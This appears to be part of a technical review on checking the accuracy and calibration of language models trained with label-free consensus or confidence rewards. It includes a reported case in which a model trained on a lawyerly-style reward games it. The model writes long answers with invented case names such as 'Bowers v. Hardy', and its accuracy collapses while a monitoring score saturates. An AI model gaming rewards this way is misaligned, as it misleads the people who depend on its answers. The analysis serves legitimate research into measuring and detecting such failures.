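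Zhang, Peng and colleagues found the same mixture of higher accuracy and higher confidence in released models trained on 14,000 mathematics problems with label-free rewards. They measured confidence as the average probability of the response's tokens. With an entropy reward, the confidence of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 rose from 0.935 to 0.978, but its ECE fell from 0.347 to 0.206 because its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 77.2%. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy rose by less than five points and its ECE rose slightly, from 0.826 to 0.833. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate on MATH-500 under the same reward, and its ECE rose from 0.514 to 0.589. A lower ECE after training with a certainty reward may therefore reflect only higher accuracy.

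### Whether a fixed target and a separate channel explain the results

These results suggest that a signal might still indicate accuracy after training if its target comes from the model before training and the model reports it through a separate channel, such as a stated number, that the reward for the answer doesn't affect. The experiments vary these two conditions, but not in a controlled way.

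| Experiment | Source of the target | Where confidence appears | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTCL | Vote shares, mostly from before training | Stated number | ECE fell on all 24 comparisons |
| TTCL without the cache | Current vote shares | Stated number | Confidence rose toward 1 on four wrong answers |
| RLSF with PPO | Frozen model's confidence | Answer tokens | ECE fell on four of six tests |
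| RLSF with DPO | Frozen model's confidence | Answer tokens | ECE fell on one of six tests |
| Entropy reward | Current model's entropy | Not described | ECE fell on both tests |

TTCL is the only method that has both a fixed target and a separate channel, and its results are by far the most consistent. The run without the cache suggests that a separate channel fails when the target is live, and the DPO result shows that a fixed target can fail when the channel is the same. This pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence that both conditions matter rests on one method, and the entropy result shows that ECE can fall when neither condition holds. A convincing test would train the same model on the same questions with each condition on and off, and report AUROC each time.

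The calibration reward also differs from the other rewards because it trains the model to match a number, which can be low, while a certainty reward always favors more confidence. Even TTCL never trained the stated confidence to go as high as possible. TTCL is therefore only loosely an exception to the rule, since it maximizes agreement on the majority answer, and the stated confidence is what stayed calibrated.

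*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) shows that when a model learns through a reward to write its confidence as text, the confidence tends to collapse to a handful of distinct values. The paper proposes reading confidence directly from the model's output probabilities instead. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* eased the problem with a supervised stage, but that stage needs correct answers, so a team without labels can't use it.

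### Wrong answers in the cache

A cache keeps later training from changing the confidence target, but it doesn't correct errors the untrained model already makes. If 90% of the untrained model's rollouts give the same wrong answer, the cache stores 0.9 for it. The correctness reward then trains the model to give that answer, and the calibration reward trains it to state a confidence of about 0.9. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply with benchmark difficulty. Stored votes are therefore least reliable on hard questions, where a team is also least likely to have an answer key.

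Initial disagreement can still be useful on hard questions. On the 2025 AIME, none of the Llama model's answers were right before or after TTCL, and its average stated confidence fell to 0.11. In Wang and colleagues' run on the same test, a different small model was also almost always wrong, but its consensus rose to nearly 1. These results show that a model that is almost always wrong can still report low confidence, as long as its votes were scattered before training and the target preserves that scatter. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models and methods differ.

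Sampling errors also last longer in the cache than in a live vote, which draws new samples every time. A share estimated from 32 rollouts has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, and with an update rate of 1% per epoch, most of that error remains in the target until training ends. Wang and colleagues compared groups of 16, 32 and 64 rollouts under live voting and found that larger groups made training more stable. Sampling more rollouts for the initial cache would be an improvement that takes little extra compute, since it happens only once.

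### New questions and repeated sampling

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested each model on the questions it was trained on. With 40 epochs of 32 rollouts, a model trained on the 30 problems of an AIME makes 1,280 attempts at each problem and gets a calibration reward for every attempt. It could learn a suitable confidence for each problem without learning anything about when it tends to be wrong. That is acceptable if a team only wants confidence on those 30 problems, but the results don't show that the model's confidence would be right on others.

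Calibration on one benchmark may not carry over to another, since the RLCR-trained Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.080 on the AMC but 0.730 on NQ. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested their TTCL-trained models on five other benchmarks, including GPQA, and found that accuracy was about the same as before, but did not measure calibration there.

The experiments also don't report consensus after training. TTCL's correctness reward still rewards every rollout that matches the stored majority answer, so agreement among the trained model's rollouts should rise much as it does under TTRL. If the model stated a confidence of 0.4 in an answer, a team that checked it by sampling the question again might find that all 32 rollouts agree. The stated confidence would then be the better guide to accuracy, because training partly caused the agreement.

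## Accuracy checks that the training did not reward

After a model is trained to maximize confidence or consensus, a check on its accuracy is useful only if training could not raise the check's score without raising accuracy. Some checks look independent of the reward, but training on the reward changes their scores anyway.

### A diagnostic that saturated with the reward

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on case citations, legal jargon and length, not on consensus or confidence. They also logged a diagnostic that was not part of the reward, the Confidence Theater Score (CTS), which measures from 0 to 1 how lawyerly a response looks, whether or not it is right.

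Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, while the average CTS rose from 0.84 to 0.98. On a set of 84 questions, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training. Afterwards, nearly all were close to 0.99, and almost every answer was wrong.

CTS uses the same three features as the reward, with different weights, and depends mostly on length. One extra citation raises the score only as much as 1.6 extra words. Under the formula, a response with no citations or jargon scores 0.44 at two words, 0.90 at 107 words (the average before training) and 0.985 at 193 words (the average afterwards). Training lengthened responses until they pressed against the 256-token limit, which raised CTS to its ceiling. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be "structurally independent" of the reward it monitors.

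CTS was a poor guide to correctness even before training, when responses with higher scores were slightly less likely to be right. The experiment therefore shows a diagnostic saturating, not a good accuracy signal becoming unreliable. It also rests on a single training run.

A check can be uninformative even if the training did not reward it. Sahoo and Shenk also tested whether the trained model's citations had a plausible form, and all 12 of the case names they extracted passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case Bowers v. Hardwick. Another of their diagnostics, which compares the gain in reward with the gain in correctness, did reveal the problem, but it requires knowing the correct answers.

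Counting the responses that gave an answer would have worked without them. The prompt asked for a last line reading "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses with such a line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. A response without an answer can't be right, so accuracy could be at most 10.9%. The share of responses with an answer limits any model's accuracy, but the limit is rarely this low. For example, the language models that collapsed under majority-vote rewards still answered nearly every question.

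### Checking votes with a program

The independence rule excludes some obvious accuracy checks. In Jin and colleagues' programming test, rewarding one certainty measure made all four measures weaker signals of accuracy. Disagreement between separately trained models remained a better signal in the image experiments, but only because training did not reward the models for agreeing. *Co-RL* (2026) trains models on labels that come from a peer's votes, so agreement between those two models would no longer be an independent check.

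A program that checks the answer seems a stronger candidate, because training can't change the rules of arithmetic. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such a check to TTRL, in a method called T3RL. For each rollout, a second language model (the verifier) writes a short Python program that redoes the calculation. The rollout counts as verified if the program's output equals its final answer. A verified rollout gets *ω* votes and any other rollout gets one:

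$$\tilde{a}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i=a],\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is verified}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the earlier example with 16 rollouts, seven gave 204 and four gave 210. Suppose two of the rollouts that gave 210 pass the check and none that gave 204 do. With *ω* = 5, the weighted count is 12 to 7, so the rollouts that gave 210 are rewarded. T3RL ended with higher accuracy than TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% with T3RL and 15.8% with TTRL.

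Majorities are wrong more often on harder questions, and the MATH-500 results by difficulty level roughly show how much more often. After ordinary TTRL, the same model was right in 95% of its responses on the easiest of the five levels and 47% on the hardest. If its votes were nearly unanimous by then, the majority was wrong on about 5% of the easiest questions and 53% of the hardest. T3RL raised accuracy on the hardest level only to 49%, so it left most of those wrong majorities in place.

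Verification changed the winning answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 questions but on only 5.4% of the much harder AIME questions, where majorities were most often wrong. One likely reason is that the program follows the rollout's reasoning. If the rollout misreads the problem, the program can correctly solve the misread problem and confirm a wrong answer. Verification is better at catching arithmetic errors, and it can't help when no rollout has the right answer.

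A check based on the question itself avoids the first problem. In the same study's logic puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies. In the paper's example, the verifier turned the puzzle's sentences into constraints, and a solver found the only assignment of truth-tellers and liars that satisfies them. Accuracy on these puzzles was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T3RL.

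The share of rollouts that pass a check could serve as an accuracy estimate, but only after a correction. If the verifier passes a fraction *s* of right rollouts and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, then

$$\text{pass rate}=A\,s+(1-A)\,f\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A=\frac{\text{pass rate}-f}{s-f}$$

where *A* is the accuracy. Estimating *s* and *f* takes labeled rollouts, and both can change as the model's solutions change. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the verifier judged 73.2% of rollouts correctly. If those rollouts came from the AIME, a verifier that rejected everything would have done better, because the model was wrong about 80% of the time or more.

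T3RL also makes verification part of the reward, because verified rollouts help choose the winning answer. Training can then favor solutions that the verifier accepts, including wrong ones. A team that wants to use the pass rate as an estimate of accuracy should keep that verifier out of training.

### Certificates that a vote is stable

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, offer statistical guarantees about a vote. If a question has *k* possible answers and the most likely one leads the runner-up by *δ* in probability, a vote among *n* independent rollouts obeys

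$$\Pr[\text{vote}\neq\text{plurality answer}]\;\le\;(k-1)\,e^{-n\delta^{2}/2}$$

The lead is usually unknown, so they also give a procedure that decides when to stop sampling. It keeps two scores, one comparing the leading answer with the runner-up and the other comparing it with all the remaining answers combined. Each vote for the leader raises both scores by a factor of at most two, and votes for other answers lower them. Sampling stops when both scores reach 1/*ε*. The probability of stopping on an answer other than the plurality answer is then at most *ε*.

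Such a certificate limits errors from sampling variation, but not errors that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues showed that more rollouts can't remove that second kind of error. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan sometimes call a certified vote "correct", but their theorem establishes only that the vote matches the model's most probable answer.

Training also makes certificates easier to get. The number of rollouts needed is roughly

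$$N\approx\frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the top two answers. With *ε* = 0.1, a question split 0.55 to 0.45 needs about 460 rollouts, and one split 0.95 to 0.05 needs about six. If training moves a question from the first split to the second, it certifies the same answer with a fraction of the sampling, even if that answer is wrong.

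They tested this by training models with a reward based on the same lead that determines the number of rollouts. The table gives the results on MATH-500, with at most 100 rollouts per question and *ε* = 0.1.

| Model | Average rollouts used, before → after | Accuracy of a 100-rollout vote, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 86.5 → 61.2 | 36.6% → 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.9 → 67.2 | 62.2% → 85.6% |

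Here the answers improved along with the certificates, but the smaller model's vote was still wrong on 19% of questions. Some of those votes may not have been certified within 100 rollouts, so 19% is not the error rate of certified answers.

In the rewarded signal's favor, the estimated lead had not saturated after this training. It was still lower and more variable on the harder levels of MATH-500. But difficulty is only a stand-in for correctness, because a model can be confidently wrong on an easy question.

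### Confidence estimators under a shift in reasoning

Another approach is to train a separate confidence estimator on labeled responses from the original model and keep using it after reinforcement learning. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* that this can fail even when the model is rewarded for correctness. Their model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to issue search queries before answering. The table shows the AUROC of several estimators on the general-knowledge questions in NQ.

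| Estimator | What it uses | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | Internal activations under small perturbations | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| MICE (random forest) | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| HTC | Summary statistics of the reasoning process | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement with the pre-trained model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
| P(Sufficient) | Whether the model has gathered enough information | 0.627 | 0.689 |

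The two estimators that read the network's internal state lost most of their ability to rank answers. Changes in reasoning seem to have caused part of the loss. Ren and colleagues took questions where the original and trained models had the same search results and final answer, then replaced the trained model's reasoning with the original's. This recovered 11% to 52% of the AUROC still missing, depending on the estimator.

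Agreement among repeated answers held up better. It was measured by keeping the reasoning fixed, sampling five short final answers, and calculating how concentrated they were. The combined score had an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 both before and after training, so it was used to adjust the ranking of an estimator trained on the original model. The adjustment raised average AUROC over four datasets from 0.704 to 0.721, but ECE got slightly worse, from 0.065 to 0.069.

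This training rewarded correct answers, not agreement. Training on a majority-vote reward would directly raise the score that the adjustment depends on. A collapsed model would give five matching answers to every question, and all three measures that make up the score would equal 1.

The adjustment also has a fourth ingredient, which compares the trained model's answers with the original model's. It is

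$$1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_{\text{before}},\pi_{\text{after}})}{\ln 2}$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If a model collapses onto an answer that originally had probability 0.95, this quantity is 0.97. For an answer that originally had 0.55, it is 0.73. So it still ranks questions by their original consensus after the other measures have become constant, although five samples per model give only a rough estimate of it.

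### Consensus recorded before training

A simpler way to keep that information is to save the vote shares and winning answers before training, much as TTCL's cache does. If training only concentrates probability on each question's plurality answer, a collapsed model gives exactly the saved answers. The average saved vote share of those answers then estimates the model's accuracy as well as it did before training. In the four-group example, the average share and the accuracy are both 76.25%.

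Real votes use a limited number of rollouts, so the estimate is slightly high. On a two-answer question whose more likely answer has probability 0.55, the winning answer's share of a 16-rollout vote averages 0.61. Over the four groups, average recorded consensus would be 77.8%, 1.5 points above the collapsed model's accuracy.

The saved answers also let a team check how much the model has changed. Training can change the correctness of a vote only on questions where the winning answer changed. If *d* is the share of such questions, then

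$$\bigl|A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}\bigr|\le d$$

where the two accuracies are those of the vote before and after training. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any reward. If 5% of the winning answers changed, the vote's accuracy moved by at most five points. In Shafayat and colleagues' run on DAPO, nearly every answer turned into 1, so *d* would have been close to 1 and the recorded consensus useless. The flip rate in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* is a similar count, but it compares consecutive steps. Small changes at each step can add up, so the comparison should be with the start.

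Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models on multiple-choice questions with a majority-vote reward. In runs that continued for 300 steps, one answer reached a probability of 95% on 1,792 questions, and the leading answer did not change afterward on any of them. Changes in the leading answer come early, on questions where two answers are close. In a simulation of one question with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the runs.

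Such early switches make the estimate only slightly worse. Suppose two answers have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, each equal to its chance of being right, and the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Expected accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.52, instead of 0.55 if the leader always won. Shared parameters can do more damage, because updates to other answers may favor one of the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues forecast the winners before training, without labels, from the starting probabilities and the network's gradients, but only for single-token answers.

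The larger danger is that a shared parameter pulls many questions to the same answer, as in the earlier example with five questions. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyzes this effect for any number of two-answer questions, half of which start out favoring each answer. The pull wins out above a critical number of questions:

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^{2}\,\ln[F^{*}/F(a)]}$$

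Here *δ* is the size of the initial random push, *λ* is the strength of the coupling, *a* is the initial confidence as a logit, *F* is the rate at which a single question sharpens, and *F\** is its maximum. For votes among three rollouts, raising the plurality answer's initial probability from 0.62 to 0.73 makes the critical number of questions about nine times larger. Above 0.79, no number of questions causes this kind of collapse. Recorded consensus is therefore safest when the model is confident and the set of questions is small. In a small Transformer, however, predictions based on the starting network underestimated how often collapse happened, so a team should still measure *d*.

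Training can also change winning answers from wrong to right. In the table of certificate results, the smaller model's vote accuracy rose by 44.6 points, so at least 44.6% of its winning answers changed. Recorded consensus would probably have been much too low. On the AMC, Wang and colleagues found that after training, the model solved some problems that the original vote had missed and failed others that the vote had solved.

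The original model can also score the trained model's answers. *BaseCal* (2026) did this and found that post-trained models were consistently worse calibrated than their base versions on TriviaQA, across three model families. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), which introduced DACA, and *SupportCal* (2026) use pre-trained models as references for the same reason. But in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, the base model's scores did worse than the trained model's own consistency for every Qwen3 model and dataset. Those were released models, and training them on majority votes would probably remove much of consistency's advantage.

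### A small labeled sample

Correct answers to a random sample of the questions give an estimate that doesn't depend on any property of the model's signals. Suppose a model has accuracy *A* on a large set of questions, and a team checks one response to each of *n* questions drawn at random. Each check is right with probability *A*, so the share of right answers has variance *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*. For samples of reasonable size, the 95% margin of error is

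$$m=1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}\;\le\;\frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The margin of error is largest at *A* = 0.5, where the variance is largest. Setting that margin to 0.05 gives *n* = (0.98/0.05)² = 384.2, so 385 questions are enough for a margin of five points. At 90% accuracy, the same sample has a margin of three points.

Consensus, confidence and the reward don't appear in the formula. Training can change *A*, but it doesn't affect which questions the team draws. The guarantee fails if the draw is not random or if training used the answers to the sampled questions.

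When the set is small, the team needs fewer labels, because the sample covers much of it. For the 1,000 questions in the first section's example, 278 labels would be enough for a margin of five points.

| Margin of error | Very large set | 1,000 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 88 | 81 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 278 | 218 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 517 | 341 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 707 | 414 |

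Very small samples are much less informative. In the legal study, the trained model gave a usable answer to only about 35 questions and was right on 65.7% of them, up from 55.6% before training. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 79%, so the model may have improved or may be doing no better than guessing. The simple margin is also misleading near 0% and 100%. If 20 of 20 answers are right, the simple margin is zero, while the Wilson interval that Sahoo and Shenk used runs from 84% to 100%.

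The same labels can test whether a signal still tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. With 385 labeled answers, about 76% of them right, a signal with no ranking ability has an AUROC between roughly 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of samples. An AUROC of 0.65 would therefore be good evidence that the signal still works, at least for the kind of questions sampled.

Labels can also correct an existing signal. The team averages the signal over all the questions, then adds the average difference between correctness and the signal on the labeled ones. In the four-group example with recorded consensus, this reduces the number of labels needed for a given margin of error by about 13%. It doesn't reduce the number when the signal is the collapsed model's final consensus, which is 1 on every question.

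A team that uses the sample to choose among checkpoints needs new labels for the final estimate. If 20 checkpoints are equally accurate and their sampling errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high. With 385 questions and 50% accuracy, that is almost five percentage points. Checkpoints from one run usually make many of the same mistakes, so the actual bias should be smaller.
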